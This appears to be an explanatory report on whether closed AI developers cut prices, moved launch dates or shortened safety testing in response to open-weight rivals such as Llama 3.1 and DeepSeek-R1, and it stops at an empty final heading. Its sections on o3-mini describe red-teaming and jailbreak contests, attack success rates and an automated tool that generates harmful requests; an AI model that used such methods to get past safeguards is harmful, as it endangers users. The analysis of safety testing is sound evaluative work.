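# How closed AI developers changed prices, release dates and safety testing in response to open-weight rivals

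## Open-weight rivals, closed developers and what counts as a response

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consist mostly of numbers called weights or parameters, which developers set through training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private, so outsiders can use these closed models only through the developer's service or a partner's. Meta, the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have all released open-weight models, whose published weights anyone can download, run and modify.

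The term "open source" implies more than "open-weight". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can't rebuild the model from scratch. The missing parts hardly matter to a company competing with such a model, because customers need only the weights to run it.

OpenAI published the weights of its first language model, GPT-1, released GPT-2 in stages, and withheld the weights starting with GPT-3. Björkegren (2026) recounts in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that OpenAI cited the harm that stronger models might do, while some observers noted that the secrecy began at about the time the models became commercially valuable. Meta released Llama in February 2023, intending the weights only for approved researchers and officials, but they leaked within about a week. That July,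 Meta made Llama 2 available for anyone to download.

Four later open releases matter for the events of 2024 to 2026:

- 23 July 2024: Llama 3.1, from Meta, with 405 billion parameters in its largest version.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in writing before it answers.
- July 2025: Kimi K2, from Moonshot AI.
- 16 July 2026: Kimi K3, also from Moonshot AI, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

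Kimi K3 has two release dates. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* records that Moonshot first offered the model only on its own platform, then published the weights eleven days later, on 27 July. Until then, K3 was in practice a closed model that Moonshot had promised to open, so nothing a competitor did in those eleven days was a response to weights that people could already download.

### Why a downloadable model presses on a closed one

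Businesses mostly buy access to models by the token, a fragment of a word. Sellers quote a price per million tokens of input (the text a customer sends) and usually a higher price per million tokens of output (the text the model returns). The developer of a closed model controls who may sell it, but any firm with suitable chips can host the same open model.

Suppose a company hosts an open-weight model on a rented server that costs $20 an hour and produces 40 million tokens an hour. Each million tokens then costs the host 50 cents. If it charges $2, another host can charge $1.50, and competition can push the price down to a little above 50 cents. The hosts don't have to recover the cost of training the model, because they never paid it. Taboga (2026) makes this point about R1 in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, writing that the cost of renting chips bounded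 its price and that no single vendor set it. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged about 27 times as much for o1-preview, at $15 and $60.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of hosting firms rose from 27 early in 2025 to 90 late in the year. Some models were available from more than 20 of them. At equal benchmark scores, open models cost about 90% less than closed ones.

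Closed developers can come under pressure even if no customer leaves. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) explains this by the outside option, meaning that a customer who could credibly go elsewhere limits what the current supplier can charge. In its example, a machine with eight A100 chips costs roughly $15,000 a month and can run a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. If a closed model costs $10 per million tokens, the machine breaks even at 1.5 billion tokens a month. A customer above that volume has a real alternative if the open model is good enough for the job.

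An open-weight alternative can also stay on the market after its developer stops offering it. DeepSeek can't recall R1 because other people have copies, and hosts can keep selling access for as long as that covers their costs. A closed competitor can end a promotional price or retire a model.

Still, open models put only a loose ceiling on closed prices. Demirer and colleagues found that, despite their lower prices, open models never took more than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes customers' requests to many models and hosts, and that closed models tended to keep higher and steadier prices. Taboga's explanation is that customers want tools, reliable capacity and a supplier they can hold to a contract as well as the model weights, and that switching takes work. By July 2026, however, the closed models of the four leading US laboratories had fallen to 23% of OpenRouter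 traffic, from 64% in January 2025, according to Taboga, although their volume had grown nearly fortyfold. But Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that their OpenRouter data cover just under 1% of the market.

*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports that the same open model can differ in quality, speed and availability from host to host, so the cheapest host may provide a worse service.

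A licence can weaken the mechanism further. Moonshot AI requires a separate agreement from any firm that sells access to models and, with its affiliates, takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. According to Interconnected, this covers almost every cloud platform that resells models. Under Kimi K2's earlier licence, large users only had to display the model's name. When the K3 weights came out, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers on OpenRouter, most of them charging Moonshot's own price of $3 for input and $15 for output. These were first-day prices, and providers may undercut Moonshot later, but open weights do not guarantee a price near cost.

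### The steps of a closed release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its procedure in detail. The order of steps is probably typical, since a public-domain template from METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, has much the same parts. The framework dates from April 2025, after Llama 3.1 and R1, and OpenAI has since announced a rewrite, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

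Training comes first. A developer can save weeks by stopping it early, but then it ships a weaker model. Rushing training can now compromise safety too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work on stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and picks one as the candidate for release. A company in a hurry can give testers an early checkpoint and keep training while they work, which brings the release forward by the length of the overlap. But the results then describe a model that customers will never use, and the later training may have added skills that nobody measured. OpenAI's rules leave some room for reduced testing of updated models. They require the full procedure for incremental updates when capabilities have risen by an unexpectedly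 significant amount, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, provides for "lighter-touch" evaluations when an updated model comes out.

OpenAI next runs internal tests for dangerous capabilities in the three areas it tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers aim to use a version that hardly ever refuses, with the best settings and tools. Every covered model goes through automated tests. If the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, wants more evidence, OpenAI runs slower checks it calls deep dives, which can include probing by human experts and studies in a biology laboratory.

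Automating safety tests is the obvious way to save time, and OpenAI cites its faster pace of releases as a reason for doing so. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the new rules came shortly after reports of much shorter safety reviews at the company. Faster testing is less thorough. Automated tests measure stand-ins for the real danger, and testers who spend less effort drawing out a model's skill are more likely to miss it. OpenAI treats any one-time measurement as a lower bound on what the model can do.

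Red teaming is testing in which people, sometimes from outside the developer, try to make a model behave harmfully. The testing window is the time between testers getting access to a version of the model and the model's release. The length of a window is hard to interpret without knowing who had access and to which version, since a company's own staff might have two months with a checkpoint that an outside group sees for six days. Outside testing is probably the easiest stage to shorten or skip. OpenAI commits to it only where it judges that a deployment warrants it and where suitable testers are available, and in the later governance document the company says only that it "may" seek outside input. When the window is short, testers drop slow work first. A developer that skips outside testing loses a check by people who have no product to release.

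The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. The group also considers what other developers have already deployed, to assess marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with available models and tools. A rival's release can therefore affect the decision. Deciding on the automated results alone is quicker than waiting for a deep dive, but it bases the decision on less evidence.

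The developer describes the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards in a system card, or model card. Publishing the card late or keeping it short saves staff time and doesn't make the model more dangerous, but outsiders then use the model without knowing which tests were run. The last step is launch, which can be public or limited to selected customers or testers. A limited release gives the company an early release date and exposes fewer people to the model while testing continues.

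### Four possible responses

A closed developer that faces a strong open model can lower its prices, offer more on its free tier, launch a model earlier than planned, or publish weights of its own.

A price cut on a model already on sale need not affect testing, because the weights and safeguards stay the same and the pre-launch test results still hold. OpenAI's examples of changes that trigger its testing rules include new frontier models, much stronger agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and the release of weights, but not price changes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches a compatible result in theory, finding that an open alternative changes what customers can fall back on but not investment in safety. The proof assumes a stylised market in which the open model behaves like the provider's own. A real company with thinner margins might still spend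 less on testing, and its price list would not show whether it had.

Wider free access also leaves the model unchanged, but more users bring more attempts at misuse. One of the safeguards OpenAI recognises is "trust-based access", the claim that the people given access will not use the model for severe harm. A company that relied on this claim would have to review its safeguards before opening the model to everyone. Free access makes little difference if any paying customer could already use the model.

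Price changes are hard to separate from releases and testing decisions when a company replaces a model with a smaller, cheaper one. Customers see a price cut, but the company has also launched a new model and has to decide what tests it needs.

Changes to the launch date affect safety testing most directly. Pre-launch testing ends when the model is released, so an earlier launch shortens it unless the time comes from somewhere else. For example, the model could have been finished and waiting. Taboga mentions speculation that US laboratories hold trained models in reserve to answer a competitor's advance, but adds that no public evidence confirms it. An earlier launch is therefore a reason to check whether testing was shortened, but does not prove that it was.

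Publishing a model's weights should mean more testing. If the weights will be public, OpenAI's rules call for testers to try fine-tuning the model (training it further on new data), because attackers could do the same. The developer also cannot fix a mistake in copies that others already hold.

### Evidence that a rival caused the change

AI model prices fall with or without open-weight rivals. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading models of 2023 had become about a thousand times cheaper by late 2025. A price cut may come from cheaper ways of running models or from competition with another closed developer. Showing that an open-weight rival caused a particular change therefore requires evidence, and there are four kinds, ranging from strong to weak.

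The best evidence of a response is a statement by the company that it acted because of the rival. Its executives know the reason, but they may also be trying to impress an audience, so a statement that names both the rival and the change is stronger evidence than general talk about competition. Such a statement is evidence only of the change it names, so an executive's remark that a launch was brought forward doesn't show whether safety testing changed.

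A departure from a schedule the company had already published comes next. If a developer announced a launch for March and shipped in January, outsiders can see how far the date moved, but they have to infer why. The rival's release is a good candidate for the cause if it fell between the announcement and the change, unless the company was ahead of schedule anyway.

Insiders' accounts are weaker evidence, because the sources are often anonymous, see only part of the company and may have a quarrel with it. Several independent accounts that agree are much stronger evidence than one. Insiders' accounts may be the only evidence of how long testing lasted, as with the reported cut in testing time before the release of OpenAI's model o3.

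Timing alone is the weakest evidence that a closed developer was responding to an open release. Björkegren's list of major releases from late 2022 to 2025 has 47 models, 23 of them open, or one open release every six or seven weeks. At that rate, the chance that an open release fell in the two weeks before a randomly chosen day is roughly one in four. The true figure is higher, since the list leaves out Moonshot AI and several other Chinese laboratories. Björkegren studies bond yields around these dates, and he can interpret his results as cause and effect only if release dates are random with respect to everything else that moves yields. It is harder to assume that release dates are random with respect to everything else that affects AI companies' decisions, because the companies may well choose their dates with one another in mind.

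*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) nevertheless states that each major open release "triggers" measurable price cuts at closed competitors. Price cuts that follow a release fit this claim, but the dates alone cannot rule out coincidence, since cuts would also follow releases if both simply happened every few weeks.

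## Llama 3.1 and the price cuts of summer 2024

Model prices had been falling since May 2024, first in China, when Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July. OpenAI had launched a much cheaper model five days before the release. Two weeks after it, OpenAI halved the input price of GPT-4o, its main model, and cut the output price by a third. Two days later Google announced cuts of more than 70% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Because prices were already falling, the dates alone don't show that Llama 3.1 forced the two closed developers to charge less.

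### The Chinese price war of May 2024

In May 2024 DeepSeek released an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V2, and charged about 1 yuan (14 US cents) per million input tokens. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a July 2024 interview with DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, puts this at one-seventh the cost of Meta's Llama 3 70B and one-seventieth the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

DeepSeek had found a way to run the model more cheaply. A language model keeps a record in memory of the text it has processed, and DeepSeek's new design needed only 5% to 13% of the usual memory for that record. This lets a host serve more customers with the same chips. Liang said the price still left DeepSeek a small profit.

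Chinese competitors followed within days. Zhipu AI was the first to cut prices, five days after DeepSeek, but only on an entry-level product. On 15 May ByteDance, which owns TikTok, priced its closed model Doubao at 0.8 yuan. On 21 May Alibaba cut the price of Qwen-Long from 20 yuan to 0.5. Baidu made two of its Ernie models free four hours later, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. Reuters' *Chinese tech giants cut prices of language models* (2024) reports that the free offer covered all business users. Le reported in the South China Morning Post that Alibaba's cuts applied to nine models in a family that included open and commercial ones.

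Liang called ByteDance "truly the first to follow" because it matched DeepSeek's price with its flagship model, and he thought this prompted the other large companies to cut their prices. He also believed that their running costs were much higher than DeepSeek's, so they were selling at a loss. If he was right, they cut prices because of competition rather than cheaper computing. But Liang ran the company that had supposedly started the price war, and he had no inside knowledge of ByteDance's decision. His account is still plausible because the two prices were close.

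The evidence suggests that Alibaba cut its prices in response to a closed rival. Analysts quoted in The Star's *Alibaba sparks China AI price war with spate of steep discounts* (2024) thought the company was probably responding to ByteDance's Doubao, and Qwen-Long's new price was lower than Doubao's. Alibaba had also cut prices on more than 100 cloud services by as much as 55% in March, before DeepSeek-V2 was released. Lim (2024), in *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up*, describes discounting as the usual tactic of China's biggest companies. Most likely, DeepSeek's open model prompted ByteDance to cut prices, ByteDance's cut prompted Alibaba's, and Alibaba's prompted Baidu's. Only ByteDance's cut would then be a direct response to an open-weight rival.

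### From GPT-4o mini to Gemini 1.5 Flash

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May at $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. On 18 July it added a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, at $0.15 and $0.60. The old budget model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, cost $0.50 and $1.50, according to *Mini but Mighty*. GPT-4o mini also replaced GPT-3.5 for free ChatGPT users the same day, which improved the free tier.

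In its launch announcement, *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), OpenAI said it had priced the model low to make AI widely accessible. It compared the model's test scores with those of two closed models, Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku. *Mini but Mighty* reports that OpenAI also told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4o mini was roughly the same size as Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the smallest Llama 3, which is an open model, but this comparison did not concern price.

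Llama 3.1 arrived five days later. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) listed more than 25 partners with services ready on the first day, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose cloud business was now selling a competitor to Gemini. Meta had also stored the largest version's weights as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers so that the model fitted on a single server. Together AI, a hosting company, first offered that version at $5 for input and $15 for output. Within 48 hours another host, DeepInfra, was charging $2.70 for input, and a third, Lepton, was close behind, according to AI News' *Too Cheap To Meter* (2024).

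On 23 July, the day Llama 3.1 came out, OpenAI let customers in its two highest usage tiers fine-tune GPT-4o mini, according to a post reproduced in LatestLY's *OpenAI Introduces Fine-Tuning for GPT-4o Mini* (2024). The first two million training tokens a day were free until 23 September, so a customer who used the whole allowance would have received 126 million free tokens. The offer looks like a response to Llama 3.1, because fine-tuning is one of the main attractions of downloadable weights and Meta advertised it prominently.

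But OpenAI had already promised on 18 July to launch fine-tuning for GPT-4o mini "in the coming days", so it would have released the feature whatever Meta did. That announcement didn't mention the free allowance, which OpenAI may have added because of Llama 3.1 or planned as an ordinary introductory discount. Google was competing on the same feature, and by 8 August it had opened fine-tuning of Gemini 1.5 Flash to all developers.

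OpenAI announced the GPT-4o price cut on 6 August, in the last lines of a long technical post, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), about a feature that makes the model's replies follow a format the developer specifies. The company gave no reason for the cut and named no competitor. The new prices, $2.50 for input and $10 for output, applied only to a new version of the model, which developers had to request by name. One developer asked on OpenAI's forum why the name "gpt-4o" didn't yet lead to the cheaper version.

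On 8 August, Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) announced in *Gemini 1.5 Flash price drop with tuning rollout complete, and more* that Google would cut the price of Gemini 1.5 Flash from 12 August. For prompts shorter than 128,000 tokens, the input price would fall by 78%, to $0.075, and the output price by 71%, to $0.30. They wrote that Google wanted to make its most popular model for high-volume work more affordable, and they did not name a competitor either.

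### GPT-4o against hosted Llama 3.1

A comparison of prices needs an assumption about how much input and output a customer buys. Ng (2024), in *Falling LLM Token Prices and What They Mean for AI Companies*, assumes 80% input and 20% output. For GPT-4o before the August cut, this gives:

0.8 × $5 + 0.2 × $15 = $7 per million tokens

After the cut it gives:

0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $10 = $4 per million tokens

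So a customer with this mix paid 43% less. The table applies the same calculation to the other models. DeepInfra's output price comes from *Prices Tumble*, a review of 2024 by DeepLearning.AI, the education company that Ng founded. Flash's old output price is calculated from the size of the cut.

| Date (2024) | Model and seller | Weights | Input | Output | 80/20 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
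| May | DeepSeek-V2, DeepSeek | open | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.17 |
| 13 May | GPT-4o, OpenAI | closed | $5.00 | $15.00 | $7.00 |
| 18 July | GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | closed | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.24 |
| 23 July | Llama 3.1 405B, Together AI | open | $5.00 | $15.00 | $7.00 |
| within 48 hours | Llama 3.1 405B, DeepInfra | open | $2.70 | $2.70 | $2.70 |
| 6 August | GPT-4o (new version), OpenAI | closed | $2.50 | $10.00 | $4.00 |
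| until 11 August | Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google | closed | $0.35 | about $1.05 | $0.49 |
| from 12 August | Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google | closed | $0.075 | $0.30 | $0.12 |

Together AI first offered Llama 3.1 405B at GPT-4o's prices. Two days later, the cheapest host charged 61% less than that on the 80/20 mix, a difference of $4.30 per million tokens. OpenAI's August price cut for GPT-4o narrowed the difference to $1.30. This is probably the best evidence that Llama 3.1 affected GPT-4o's price.

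The fall from $7 to $2.70 was one company undercutting another, though, and more expensive offers remained. Microsoft's Azure charged $5.33 and $16, or about $7.46 on the same mix, so a business that bought Llama 3.1 405B from Microsoft paid more than OpenAI had charged for GPT-4o even before the cut. A later LLM Reference listing still shows Together AI at its original price.

Some customers could also get GPT-4o for less than DeepInfra's price. From 6 August, GPT-4o was cheaper for customers whose tokens were more than about 97% input, as can happen when a program reads long documents and returns short answers. Customers who could wait up to 24 hours for an answer paid OpenAI half price, which Ng puts at $2 for his mix of input and output tokens.

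Hosting companies eventually stopped selling access to Llama 3.1 405B by the token. By May 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Llama 3.1 Instruct 405B API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed no providers for the model, although anyone could still download the weights.

### Whether Llama 3.1 caused the cuts

GPT-4o mini came out before Llama 3.1, so it can't have been a response to the released weights. OpenAI could have cut prices in anticipation of Llama 3.1, but there is no sign of this in its announcement or the press coverage of it.

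OpenAI may also have been running the new version of GPT-4o before Llama 3.1 came out. A sample reply in its post of 6 August carries a timestamp that corresponds to 21 July, two days before Meta's release. Even if the timestamp is genuine, OpenAI could have settled on the price at any time before the announcement, so this is only weak evidence about whether Llama 3.1 influenced the price.

Llama 3.1 405B could put pressure on GPT-4o only if it was also good enough to replace it. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* gives it 128 on an index that combines many benchmarks, the same as GPT-4o and two points below Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Llama Llama-3-405B*, Mowshowitz (2024) concluded from early user feedback that the model was weaker than GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet. He saw little reason to choose it for ordinary use through a chat window or a paid service, though he granted that open models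 had advantages in cost, privacy and freedom. Llama 3.1 was close enough in quality for customers to use the threat of switching in negotiations, but many would have had to accept a somewhat worse model.

OpenAI also sold a cheaper closed model, GPT-4o mini, for less than a tenth of DeepInfra's price for Llama 3.1 405B. In a public ranking based on users' votes, which AI News reproduced on 9 August, GPT-4o was second, GPT-4o mini third and Llama 3.1 405B fourth. So customers who thought GPT-4o too expensive didn't have to leave OpenAI to save money, and the threat from Llama was smaller than the $4.30 difference suggests.

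Competition between OpenAI and Google, another closed developer, explains more of the sequence. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro cost $3.50 for input and $10.50 for output at the time, according to Techzine, or $4.90 on the 80/20 mix. That was below GPT-4o's old price of $7 but above its new price of $4. Technology reporters also linked the August cut to Google. Neowin's headline was *OpenAI cuts GPT-4o prices, launches Structured Outputs amidst price war with Google*, and ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s GPT-4o updates* described the cut as "reportedly aimed to compete with Google Gemini". Neither article is an insider's account. Google later cut Gemini 1.5 Pro to $1.25 and $5, or $2 on the same mix, half of what OpenAI was charging for GPT-4o.

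The new prices of Gemini 1.5 Flash were exactly half those of GPT-4o mini, for both input and output. They also matched what OpenAI charged for GPT-4o mini when customers accepted a delay, as Willison (2024) noted in *Gemini 1.5 Flash price drop*. Google very likely looked at OpenAI's price list when setting them. Llama 3.1 405B is a poor explanation for the cut, since even at DeepInfra it cost more than five times as much as Flash had before the cut.

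DeepSeek-V2 is the open model more likely to have pushed down prices at the cheap end. It cost $0.17 on the 80/20 mix, less than GPT-4o mini and about a third of Flash's old price. AI News suggested that its pricing "may have set off the price war", but its only evidence was the price itself.

Prices were falling before any of these models came out. OpenAI put the drop at 99% per token between a weaker model of 2022 and GPT-4o mini. On Ng's mix, GPT-4 cost $36 per million tokens in March 2023 and GPT-4o cost $7 in May 2024, a fall of about 75% a year. At that rate the price would have reached about $5 by early August 2024. OpenAI charged $4, so the cut was somewhat ahead of the trend. But OpenAI changes its prices in jumps, so a $1 gap just after a cut is weak evidence that prices had begun to fall faster. Meta's earlier Llama models may also have contributed to the trend, so it may not show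 how prices would have fallen without open rivals.

Ng cited the release of open-weight models, including Llama 3.1, as one of the forces pushing prices down, and expected better chips to lower them further. *Prices Tumble* also lists open models as a cause, alongside more efficient designs and growing demand from AI agents. Both pieces come from the same publisher, so they amount to roughly one opinion, and Ng was describing the market from outside OpenAI and Google. Neither company said it cut prices because of an open model, and no insider account to that effect has come to light.

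The argument that Llama 3.1 caused the August price cuts therefore depends on the timing and on the model's low price at hosts like DeepInfra. Llama 3.1 may well have added to the pressure on OpenAI to cut GPT-4o's price. GPT-4o mini was the obvious target of the Gemini 1.5 Flash cut.

In September, OpenAI introduced o1-preview, a reasoning model that no other company could yet match, at $24 on the 80/20 mix, six times GPT-4o's new price. This is consistent with competition from either open or closed models, because OpenAI charged more when it had no close competitor of either kind.

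### Launch dates and safety tests

There is no evidence that OpenAI or Google moved a launch date or shortened a safety test because of Llama 3.1. Neither company is known to have changed its release schedule that summer, and no testers are known to have said that Meta's release reduced their time. OpenAI reportedly rushed its testing of GPT-4o, but that model launched in May, two months before Llama 3.1.

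Safety testing is relevant to OpenAI's lower prices because they came with new models. Google only changed the price of a model already on sale.

OpenAI said that GPT-4o mini had the same built-in safeguards as GPT-4o, and that the company had assessed them with automated and human tests under its Preparedness Framework. It also cited more than 70 outside experts, but they had tested GPT-4o, and OpenAI said only that their findings had helped to improve both models. GPT-4o's system card was still "forthcoming" nine weeks after that model's launch, so outsiders couldn't check how far the earlier results applied to GPT-4o mini. Any gaps in this testing predate the release of Llama 3.1.

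OpenAI released the August version of GPT-4o after Llama 3.1 came out. It was a different checkpoint from the one launched in May, because OpenAI had trained it further to handle complicated formats. In the announcement, OpenAI promised that the new feature would follow existing safety policies and that the model could still refuse unsafe requests, but it gave no safety test results for the new version. OpenAI may have run a full set of tests, or decided that a modest update needed only a few. Without a published record of the tests run on this version and the previous one, nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI tested the new version less thoroughly.

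## DeepSeek-R1 and the launch of o3-mini in January 2025

DeepSeek released its open-weight reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI introduced o1-preview. For a mix of 80% input and 20% output tokens, R1 cost 88 cents per million tokens, compared with $24 for o1-preview. People could also use R1 for free in DeepSeek's chatbot.

R1 was also close to o1 in quality. DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that in DeepSeek's own tests R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks, including two sets of maths problems and SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. DeepSeek also released smaller models derived from R1, and one of them, with 32 billion parameters, outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on every benchmark DeepSeek tried. OpenAI was about to replace o1-mini with o3-mini. R1 and the smaller models therefore threatened both the expensive and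 the cheap end of OpenAI's range of reasoning models.

OpenAI had some warning of R1, because DeepSeek had already shown a preview called R1-Lite. On 20 December, *Live blog* (Willison, 2024) listed R1-Lite among the models similar to o1, along with one from Alibaba and one from Google. OpenAI may have had these competitors in mind when it scheduled o3-mini that month, but R1 itself can only have influenced what OpenAI did after its release on 20 January.

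### From the December preview to the launch

OpenAI announced o3-mini a month before R1 came out, so the order of events is fairly clear:

- 20 December 2024: OpenAI previewed o3 and o3-mini. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company planned to launch o3-mini "around the end of January" and the full o3 "shortly after that". Quartz reported the same plan. Outside safety researchers could apply for early access until 10 January.
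- 4 January 2025: OpenAI made a near-final checkpoint of o3-mini available in the Gray Swan Arena, where people compete to get past a model's safeguards.
- 17 January: Altman thanked the outside testers. He said that OpenAI had finalised a version of o3-mini and would launch it in a couple of weeks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes 'o3 mini' reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* (2025).
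- 20 January: DeepSeek released R1.
- 23 January: Altman promised o3-mini to free ChatGPT users, in a post that TechRadar's *ChatGPT o3-mini will be free for all* reproduced.
- About 28 January: Altman responded to R1 on X and wrote, "we will pull up some releases".
- 31 January: OpenAI launched o3-mini and published its system card.

### The report of an early launch

On the day of the launch, Wired reported that OpenAI was releasing o3-mini ahead of schedule. investingLive's *OpenAI to launch new o3 model for free today* (2025) quoted the report and presented the launch as a response to DeepSeek. It added that Wired had described friction inside OpenAI over releasing products. But OpenAI maintained that o3-mini had come out on its original schedule, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Reasoning in High Gear*.

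OpenAI's public statements before R1's release fit the denial. In December, Altman had said o3-mini would launch at the end of January, and on 17 January he said it would launch in a couple of weeks. OpenAI launched it on 31 January. Shortly before the launch, BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* expected OpenAI to keep to its December schedule and saw no necessary connection with R1.

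Wired's sources may have been describing an internal schedule that OpenAI never published, in which case both accounts could be partly right. For example, OpenAI could have privately planned to launch on 7 February, which would still have been "around the end of January". Launching on 31 January would then have cut the time between the finalised version and the release from three weeks to two. Losing that week would matter if OpenAI was still running tests in the final week. A much larger shift is hard to reconcile with what Altman wrote on 17 January, unless the internal plan slipped after that and OpenAI then brought the date forward again.

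o3-mini was unfinished in some ways at launch, which might mean OpenAI rushed it. In its launch post, *OpenAI o3-mini*, OpenAI (2025) called the model's web search "an early prototype" and said Enterprise customers would get access in February. Among developers, only those in the higher usage tiers got access on the first day. Users couldn't attach files, which Mowshowitz (2025), in *o3 mini early days*, considered a huge handicap. But companies often release software in stages, and Altman had promised in mid-January to launch in ChatGPT and for developers at the same time, so OpenAI had more to finish by one date.

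So OpenAI probably released o3-mini within a few days of when it had intended. Without a second source or an internal date, the Wired report does not outweigh two public statements that OpenAI made before it had seen R1.

### Which version the testers had

OpenAI could have done little safety testing and still launched o3-mini on time. Readers can check part of this in the system card published with the model, where OpenAI (2025) stated which checkpoint it had used for which tests.

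OpenAI tested two main checkpoints of o3-mini. It gave a near-final one to red teamers and used it in two studies in which people judged how persuasive the model's writing was. It then made what it called "small incremental post training improvements" and released the result. OpenAI wrote that all its other evaluations except one coding test used the final model. Many of the tests for dangerous capabilities also used a research version that OpenAI had trained to be helpful without teaching it to refuse harmful requests.

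| Test | Version tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak contest at Gray Swan | near-final | average success rate of attacks 3.6%, against 1.9% for o1 |
| Red teaming alongside GPT-4o and o1 | near-final | about as safe as o1, safer than GPT-4o |
| Persuasion study against human-written arguments | near-final | more persuasive about 80–90% of the time |
| Persuasion study against other models | near-final | less persuasive than the latest GPT-4o |
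| SWE-bench Verified with OpenAI's internal tools | non-final | 61% |
| SWE-bench Verified with a public set-up | final | 39% |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | final | solved 21% |
| Week-long study with seven biology experts | research version | all seven found it significantly useful |

In the red teaming, testers saw unlabeled answers from o3-mini, o1 and GPT-4o side by side. They wrote prompts they thought would produce something harmful, then rated how safe each answer was. Other red teamers and an outside data company rated the same conversations. OpenAI counted only conversations in which at least one answer seemed unsafe. By the testers' ratings, o3-mini won 51.9% of its comparisons with o1, with a margin of 3.8 percentage points, so the two were about equally safe.

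The final checkpoint differed only slightly from the version the red teamers tested, and OpenAI judged that their findings still held. That is plausible because both versions came from the same base model, but even a little late training can change how a model refuses requests. OpenAI did not report repeating the red teaming on the final version, so readers have to rely on its judgement about how well the released model withstood skilled human attackers.

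o3-mini was the first model that OpenAI rated Medium for autonomy, its measure of how well a model can carry out long tasks and AI research by itself. OpenAI cited the model's results on SWE-bench, a coding test, as the reason. The higher score, 61%, came from a slightly earlier version than the one released, using better tools. Testing the earlier version did no obvious harm here, because the result supported a higher risk rating.

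OpenAI named 31 individual red teamers in the o3-mini card but only one red-teaming organisation, Gray Swan. *Early access for safety testing*, which opened applications for early access in December, had described OpenAI's usual process as including outside testing organisations and the American and British AI safety institutes. These groups may have tested o3-mini without being mentioned in the card. OpenAI said it had used "the same approach" to safety evaluations and red teaming as for o1, but readers cannot confirm this from the card alone.

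### Outside testers in the last ten days

Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*, describe tests that two Spanish universities ran on a beta version between 21 and 29 January. The tests began after R1 came out and ended two days before o3-mini launched.

Their tool, ASTRAL, uses one language model to write harmful requests. It combines 14 subjects, such as terrorism and self-harm, with six styles of writing and five ways of persuading, and in some versions it searches recent news for material. The tool sends each request to the model under test. A third model then judges whether the reply is safe, and the researchers check by hand the replies it marks as unsafe or unclear. With 15 requests for each combination in their newer set, they had:

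14 × 6 × 5 × 15 = 6,300 requests

The team tested o3-mini with 10,080 prompts, including 3,780 from an older set, and confirmed 87 unsafe replies, a little under 1%. On the older set they confirmed 32, while their earlier study had found 215 for GPT-4o.

The comparison is less favourable to o3-mini than it looks, because the researchers counted rejected requests as safe. OpenAI's service rejected 4,491 requests, about 45%, for breaking its usage policy, probably before they reached the model. With two days left before the launch, the researchers didn't know whether OpenAI would keep the filter for the public version, and they recommended running the blocked requests again if it didn't.

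Altman announced on 17 January that OpenAI had finalised a version of o3-mini, three days before R1 came out and four days before the Spanish team began its first set of tests. OpenAI had evidently decided before R1's release not to wait for every early-access tester, so the late testing doesn't show that R1 made it hurry. It had told applicants in December that the early-access programme was "not a replacement" for its formal testing. Arrieta and colleagues ran both of their test sets in full and don't mention a shortage of time.

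This team had at least ten days for testing, from its first tests on 21 January to the launch. The Gray Swan contestants had 27 days with a different version. Neither figure measures how long OpenAI's own staff had with the final checkpoint, the period that an earlier launch would most likely have shortened.

### What R1 could still have changed

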